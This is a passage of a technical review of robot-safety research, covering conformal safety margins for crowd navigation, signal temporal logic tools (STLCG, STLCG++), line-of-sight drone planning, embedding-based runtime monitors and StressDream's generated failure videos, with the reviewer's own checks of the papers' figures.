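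Each plan took 0.076 seconds to compute. The combined planner had no collisions on two sets of recorded trajectories, one of which included cyclists, and collided in 1% of runs in a simulated crowd that reacted to the robot. In that crowd, flow matching alone collided in 22.3% of runs and the sampling stage alone in 6.7%.

### Setting the safety margin from past errors

A faster planner can correct its forecasts more often, but some will still be wrong. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2025), Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues estimate how much room a robot should leave for those errors. Jake Gonzales works in the university's electrical and computer engineering department. Leung and Lillian Ratliff advised the project equally.

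Their filter calculates a barrier value, dh/dt + α(h) minus a small allowance for the time between commands. Positive values satisfy the CBF condition. The true value depends on what the person does next, so the robot has to use a prediction. The filter accepts a command only if the predicted value is at least λ, the safety margin.

Conformal risk control chooses λ from past prediction errors. It calculates how far each error exceeded λ, counting zero if it did not, and finds the smallest λ that keeps the average excess at or below a chosen level. The paper also calls this level α, but it is unrelated to the α in the CBF condition. Suppose 98 out of 100 past errors were 0.5 or less and the other two were 0.9 and 1.1. With λ = 0.5, the excesses are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.01 over the 100 cases. If the chosen level is 0.01, then 0.5 is the smallest λ allowed.

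The full method also corrects for the amount of data. It weights the errors unequally because conformal methods normally assume that the order of the data does not matter, but each state of a moving robot depends on the one before.

A single λ would be too large for an empty corridor or too small for a busy one, so Gonzales and colleagues calculated margins for many simulated encounters and trained a small neural network to predict the margin from the robot's state, the person's predicted state, the distance between them, the predicted barrier value and the time. The network updates λ at every step. In the crowd tests, the forecasts came from a diffusion model adapted from CoBL-Diffusion.

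The team ran 100 head-on encounters with one person, who passed on a random side, and 500 runs in crowds.

| Method | Crowd: collisions | Constraint violations | Goal reached | Head-on: collisions | Constraint violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBF filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 15% | 78% |
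| Sampling-based planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% | – | – | – |

The adaptive margin gave the best compromise. With it, the robot in one crowd scene slowed and waited for a pedestrian to pass, while the plain filter took the robot across the pedestrian's path and into a collision. The fixed margin made the robot so cautious that it seldom reached its destination. Even the adaptive filter appears to have violated its safety constraint at least once in 53.2% of crowd runs. This interpretation is inferred from the reported percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of runs.

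### Checking the 99% guarantee

The paper also offers a theorem, which relies on Markov's inequality: if a quantity that is never negative averages 0.01, it can exceed 1 at most 1% of the time. Applied to the excess error, this turns a limit on the average into a limit on a probability. The filter has to add an extra margin to λ:

extra margin = (α + β) / γ

Here α is the chosen average excess, and β allows for the dependence between successive data points. The value of β is hard to calculate, but the authors expect it to be small. By the theorem, if the robot is safe now and picks a command that meets the enlarged margin, it will be safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − γ.

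Gonzales and colleagues set α = 0.01 in every experiment, describe the target as 99% safety, and write that this α "should roughly relate to γ = 0.99". By this report's own calculation, putting γ = 0.99 into the theorem gives a guaranteed probability of 1 − 0.99, or 1%, and a 99% guarantee requires γ = 0.01. The extra margin is then at least 0.01/0.01 = 1, even if β is zero.

An extra margin of 1 would be practical. The paper's barrier function is the squared distance minus 1, so for a robot and a person both standing still, the margin would raise the minimum separation from 1 m to about 1.4 m, before adding λ. But the filter that the paper describes for use on the robot omits the extra margin, so the theorem does not cover that filter. A smaller α would reduce the margin but would require a larger λ and more calibration data.

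The head-on test raises a separate problem because the barrier function depends only on positions, while the robot's commands are steering and acceleration. Neither can change the robot's velocity instantly, so no command immediately alters how fast the gap is closing. As with the robot that could not brake in time for the wall, a valid function would need to account for velocity.

Even a sound 99% guarantee would cover only one 0.1-second step, and a head-on run has 80 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, about 55% of runs would contain at least one failure. If failures can depend on each other, the theorem guarantees only a 20% chance of a fully safe run. To guarantee 99% over the whole run by adding up the risks, γ would have to be 0.000125. With α still at 0.01, the extra margin would be 80, and a stationary robot would have to stay 9 m from a stationary person.

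This also makes the 53.2% violation rate hard to interpret. It could be consistent with 99% safety at each step, but the paper does not report how many individual steps were unsafe. The paper says the robot fell slightly short of its 99% target because of errors in the network that predicts the margin, and acknowledges that in practice "we cannot fully guarantee theoretical safety of our system".

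Gonzales and colleagues also warn that performance will suffer if people behave differently from those in the training data, since the forecasts, the calculated margins and the network all depend on that data. The pedestrian recordings contained no robots, and people may well walk differently around one. Yao et al. (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, tested for this kind of change by trying their conformal method on simulated crowds that walked at different speeds, followed different behaviour rules or moved in groups. They then tested it on a real robot among people, whereas Gonzales and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation.

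## Stating requirements precisely and testing against them

A cost function for planning a robot's path among pedestrians combines several demands into one total, so a low total does not show whether the robot kept its distance from people. Engineers can state each demand separately in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time. An STL rule combines comparisons, such as "the distance is more than 2 m", with words such as "always", "eventually" or "until".

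### Rules with a margin

STL also defines a rule's robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates the rule. Suppose the rule is "always stay at least 2 m away" and the robot's distances from a person are 3.0, 2.4 and 2.6 m. The margins are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 m. Because the rule must hold at every moment, its robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4 m. If the second distance had been 1.7 m, the robustness would have been −0.3 m, with the negative sign indicating a violation.

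"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead. For "eventually come within 2.5 m", the same distances give margins of −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 m, so the robustness is 0.1 m. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, again 0.1 m. If a rule combines a distance limit with a speed limit, this step compares metres with metres per second, so the designer has to scale them first.

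*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) made it possible to optimise a plan or a neural network against such a rule. Leung did this work at Stanford, which led the project, with a co-author at the Toyota Research Institute. Their tool, STLCG, turns a rule into a graph of simple operations. Standard machine-learning software can then work backwards through the graph to calculate how a small change in each signal value would alter the robustness.

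An exact minimum gives this software little information. In the example, the gradient depends only on the 2.4 m distance and ignores the 2.6 m one, which is nearly as close. STLCG can use a smooth approximation instead. With a sharpness setting of 10, the approximation puts 88% of the gradient on the 2.4 m distance and 12% on the 2.6 m one. One version estimates the robustness at 0.39 m, slightly too low, and another at 0.43 m, slightly too high. A planner that relied on the higher estimate could accept a path that narrowly breaks the rule, so it makes sense to check the final path with the exact minimum.

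In one planning test, a simulated robot had to spend five time steps in each of two boxes on the way to its goal, without entering a circular region. Leung and colleagues penalised any plan with a robustness below 0.05. Starting from a straight line that violated these requirements, gradient descent found a path that met them.

They used a similar penalty to train neural networks. One network learned to predict the next ten steps of a signal, and the team penalised longer forecasts that did not eventually settle between 0.4 and 0.6. After training, the network's forecasts settled in that range, even though the training recordings ended too early to show the signal doing so. In both cases the penalty is weighed against other goals, so the result is not guaranteed to satisfy the rule.

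### Checking every moment at once

STLCG works backwards through a signal one step at a time, which is slow when the signal is long. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced this step-by-step process with masks, a technique from transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Parv Kapoor is at Carnegie Mellon University, and Mizuta and Leung worked on the project at CTRL.

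With a fourth distance of 2.9 m added to the example, the margins are 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 m. The rule is now "stay at least 2 m away at this step and the next". STLCG++ makes one copy of the margins for each starting step, masks the values outside that copy's two-step window, and computes the minimum of every copy at once. The first copy keeps 1.0 and 0.4, so its minimum is 0.4. The next two copies give 0.4 and 0.6. The fourth window runs past the end of the recording, so the user has to choose a value to assume for the missing step.

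The memory needed for the copies grows with the square of the signal's length, or with its cube for "until". Kapoor and colleagues timed six rules on signals of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, masking cut the computing time by about 85% in the PyTorch software library and 95% in the JAX library. On an ordinary processor, the JAX version took about nine times as long as STLCG for the "until" rule.

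They also report a speed-up of more than 1,000 times for the narrower task of trying many time windows for one simple "always" rule. On a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip, STLCG++ evaluated 90,000 windows on a 20-step signal in 1.87 milliseconds. STLCG went through 190 windows one after another in 5.25 seconds, or 27.6 milliseconds each. The stated time per window for STLCG++ is 20.78 microseconds, but 1.87 milliseconds divided by 90,000 is about 21 nanoseconds. One of these figures must be wrong, but either gives a speed-up of more than 1,000 times per window.

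Masks also let the software adjust a rule's time bounds, a problem that Leung and her co-authors had left open in 2020. Normally a moment is either inside the time window or outside it, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. STLCG++ can soften the window's edges, so that moments near a boundary count partly, and sharpen the edges as the optimisation proceeds.

Kapoor and colleagues used soft edges to plan a path that stopped in a target region on the way to a goal. The optimiser changed the path and the timing of the stop, which moved from 14–82% of the journey to 37–84%. This is useful when the timing is only a preference. For a safety rule, an engineer would need to fix the bounds, because the optimiser could otherwise relax the rule instead of improving the path.

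In another test, the team searched noisy data for the longest window in which the signals stayed positive, and recovered the window built into the data. The team also used STL robustness to guide a diffusion planner, in place of the CBF and goal rewards in CoBL-Diffusion. In batches of 128 paths, 52% satisfied a rule about visiting two regions in order, and 62.5% satisfied a rule that set a time for the second visit. The robustness values can at least be used to identify which paths to discard.

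### Keeping landmarks in view between time steps

STLCG and STLCG++ evaluate a signal only at its sampled time steps, so they can miss a drone losing sight of a landmark between two of them. The planner that Hayner, Carson and colleagues (2024) present in *Continuous-Time Line-of-Sight Constrained Trajectory Planning for 6-Degree of Freedom Systems* also enforces line-of-sight constraints between time steps. The University of Washington led the project, with a co-author at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

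The planner represents a camera's view as a cone fixed to the drone, so the view swings whenever the drone tilts to accelerate. A function g is positive when a landmark lies outside the cone and zero or negative otherwise. The planner requires that, over the whole flight,

∫ max(0, g)² dt = 0

The squared term is never negative, so time spent with the landmark well inside the cone cannot cancel out a moment outside it. The planner tracks the running total as an extra variable, alongside the drone's position and speed. The optimisation needs a little slack, so the planner lets the total grow by about 0.0001 between planning points, which leaves very small violations possible.

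In a simulated race, a drone had to fly through ten gates as fast as possible while keeping ten landmarks in view. With 22 planning points, the continuous-time planner had an average violation of 0.0017, while a version that checked visibility only at the planning points had an average violation of 22.35. Using 132 points reduced that version's average violation to 0.0031, but it then took 300 seconds to compute a plan, compared with about 6 for the continuous-time planner.

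The other task was to film a moving subject. With ten points, the continuous-time planner had a violation of 0.0086, while the other version had one of 3.76. With 45 points, the other version reduced its violation to 0.0046 but took 2.65 seconds, compared with 1.19 seconds for the continuous-time planner.

The stricter constraint generally made flights longer or increased fuel use. The planner was also given the location of every landmark and the film subject's future movements, and its cone does not account for objects that block the view.

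In an earlier University of Washington project, *HALO*, Hayner, Buckner and colleagues (2023) combined laser-based hazard detection with a planner that keeps several landing sites within reach for as long as possible. On simulated Martian terrain, the system landed successfully more often and used less fuel than a planner that did not adapt to new observations.

### Rules about what a camera sees

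Unlike a landmark's position, "the gripper is holding the cup" is hard to express as a comparison between numbers. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write such rules in terms of images. Carnegie Mellon led the work, with the company General Robotics and Leung at Washington. The method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of similar scenes should lie close together.

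To define the predicate "object not grasped", an engineer supplies reference images of the object outside the gripper's hold, and the encoder converts them to embeddings. For each new camera frame, the monitor measures the distance to the nearest reference. The predicate is true if that distance is no more than a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.409 and four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018, so the rule "the object always stays ungrasped" fails at the fourth frame, where the gripper has taken hold.

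The team set the threshold using recordings in which they knew which frames showed the concept. One method chooses the threshold with the best F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the monitor catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. The other is conformal prediction, which is related to the conformal risk control in the pedestrian filter. Among the frames in each recording that show the concept, it takes the one furthest from the references. With 40 recordings and an accepted error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. If new runs resemble the old ones, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in all the frames of a run that show it.

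This guarantee covers only one kind of mistake. A generous threshold makes the monitor more likely to classify the object as ungrasped, which prevents false alarms under the rule above but can let a real grasp go unnoticed. An engineer more worried about missing a grasp should define the predicate as "object grasped" and forbid it.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated robot arms that stacked blocks, sorted them by colour and moved objects past a wall. Its average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing methods that also use embeddings. With the conformal threshold, the score fell to 0.789, which removed the advantage. No method scored above 0.593 on sorting. In the pick-and-place task, the monitor agreed with the simulator on 97.3% of frames for grasping and 91.4% for placing, and it got their order right in all 24 runs.

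The team also tested the monitor on DROID, a dataset of recordings from real robot arms. On five multi-stage tasks, the monitor had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and matched the ground truth on 94% of frames. It got the order of the stages right in four of the five. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.390 and matched on 57% of frames, but a current model would have been a harder comparison.

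The monitor did much worse at recognising when a gripper had released an object. In 15 DROID episodes it agreed with the ground truth on only 16.3% of frames, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. It detected every release, but only because it reported one in almost every frame. Its 100% score for the order of grasp and release means little, since every episode contained both events in that order and a monitor that constantly reports releases will always find one after a grasp.

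The method therefore works only if the encoder separates the situations that the rule needs to distinguish. For DROID, the team chose an encoder trained on DROID videos because it separated these situations better than a general-purpose one. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may not have an encoder trained on similar videos.

### Generating failures to test a robot

Testing a robot before it fails requires examples of failure, which are rare in recordings. Surprise potential picks out tense encounters from existing data, and Leung's CAREER project will collect new ones. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) generates examples instead. Carnegie Mellon led this project with NVIDIA Research, and Leung, a co-author, is affiliated with both NVIDIA and the University of Washington.

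StressDream uses a video world model, which takes recent camera images and a robot's planned actions and generates a video of what might happen next. The team used diffusion models, in which the video depends only on the starting noise once the images and actions are fixed. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, some noise samples produce a video of a spill and others do not. An engineer who generates a single video could easily miss the spill.

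StressDream searches for noise that produces it. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the video, such as whether beans have spilled, and the score is

log p(yes) − log p(no)

Gradient ascent changes the noise to raise this score, over 10 steps for manipulation and 20 for driving. If the noise changes too much, it no longer resembles the noise the world model was trained on, and the video stops making sense. StressDream therefore also rewards noise that looks statistically ordinary, and penalises unusual vector lengths, correlations and repeating patterns. In the driving model, the noise is a vector of 921,600 numbers, and a random sample almost always has a length close to 960, the square root of that count.

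Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car that steers the wrong way in 20% of its steps. They knew the car's true dynamics, so they could work out which of 5,000 trajectories might enter a forbidden zone. StressDream found possible failures more reliably than random sampling did. It rarely produced impossible ones, but it produced many without the plausibility terms.

For driving, they steered 2.5-second videos towards events such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging in 100 scenes, and towards a crash in 200 more. A separate evaluation model scored the steered videos as closer matches to the described events than the best random samples made with the same budget. On five examples of rare events, 20 steps of steering also beat 40 random samples. The original world model, trained without crash videos, could not produce a convincing crash even with steering; in one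 scene, the other vehicle disappeared.

The manipulation tests covered six tasks, including pouring coffee beans and putting a knife in a light bowl. The team took the actions from 100 recorded failures and checked whether the generated videos also ended in failure. Steering raised the share of videos ending in failure from 54% to 94%. It also generated videos of failure for some runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these runs may have been risky and succeeded by luck, which could be tested by repeating the same actions several times.

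They then used the generated failures to improve a robot policy, a model that chooses actions from camera images and instructions. They retrained it on 40 successful demonstrations per task, but gave a demonstration only a tenth of the usual weight if steering could make it fail. The success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task. In every task, the retrained policy did better than one trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. The team did not compare it with a policy trained with low weight on randomly chosen demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying the risky ones.

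Still, the improvement is a reason to take the generated failures seriously. Each one shows that the world model can continue the scene to a failure from ordinary-looking noise. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may not be physically possible, because the model may have learned the physics wrongly. The video also does not indicate how often the failure would happen, because the method looks for the worst case. A search that finds no failure does not show that an action is safe either, because it explores only noise close to its starting point and cannot produce events that the model never learned.

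Each generated failure is therefore a prediction that still needs checking. An engineer can repeat a suspicious movement with a real bag of coffee beans in a few minutes. Checking a predicted collision with a pedestrian would take a test track and a dummy, or a simulator whose physics someone has already compared with real crashes.
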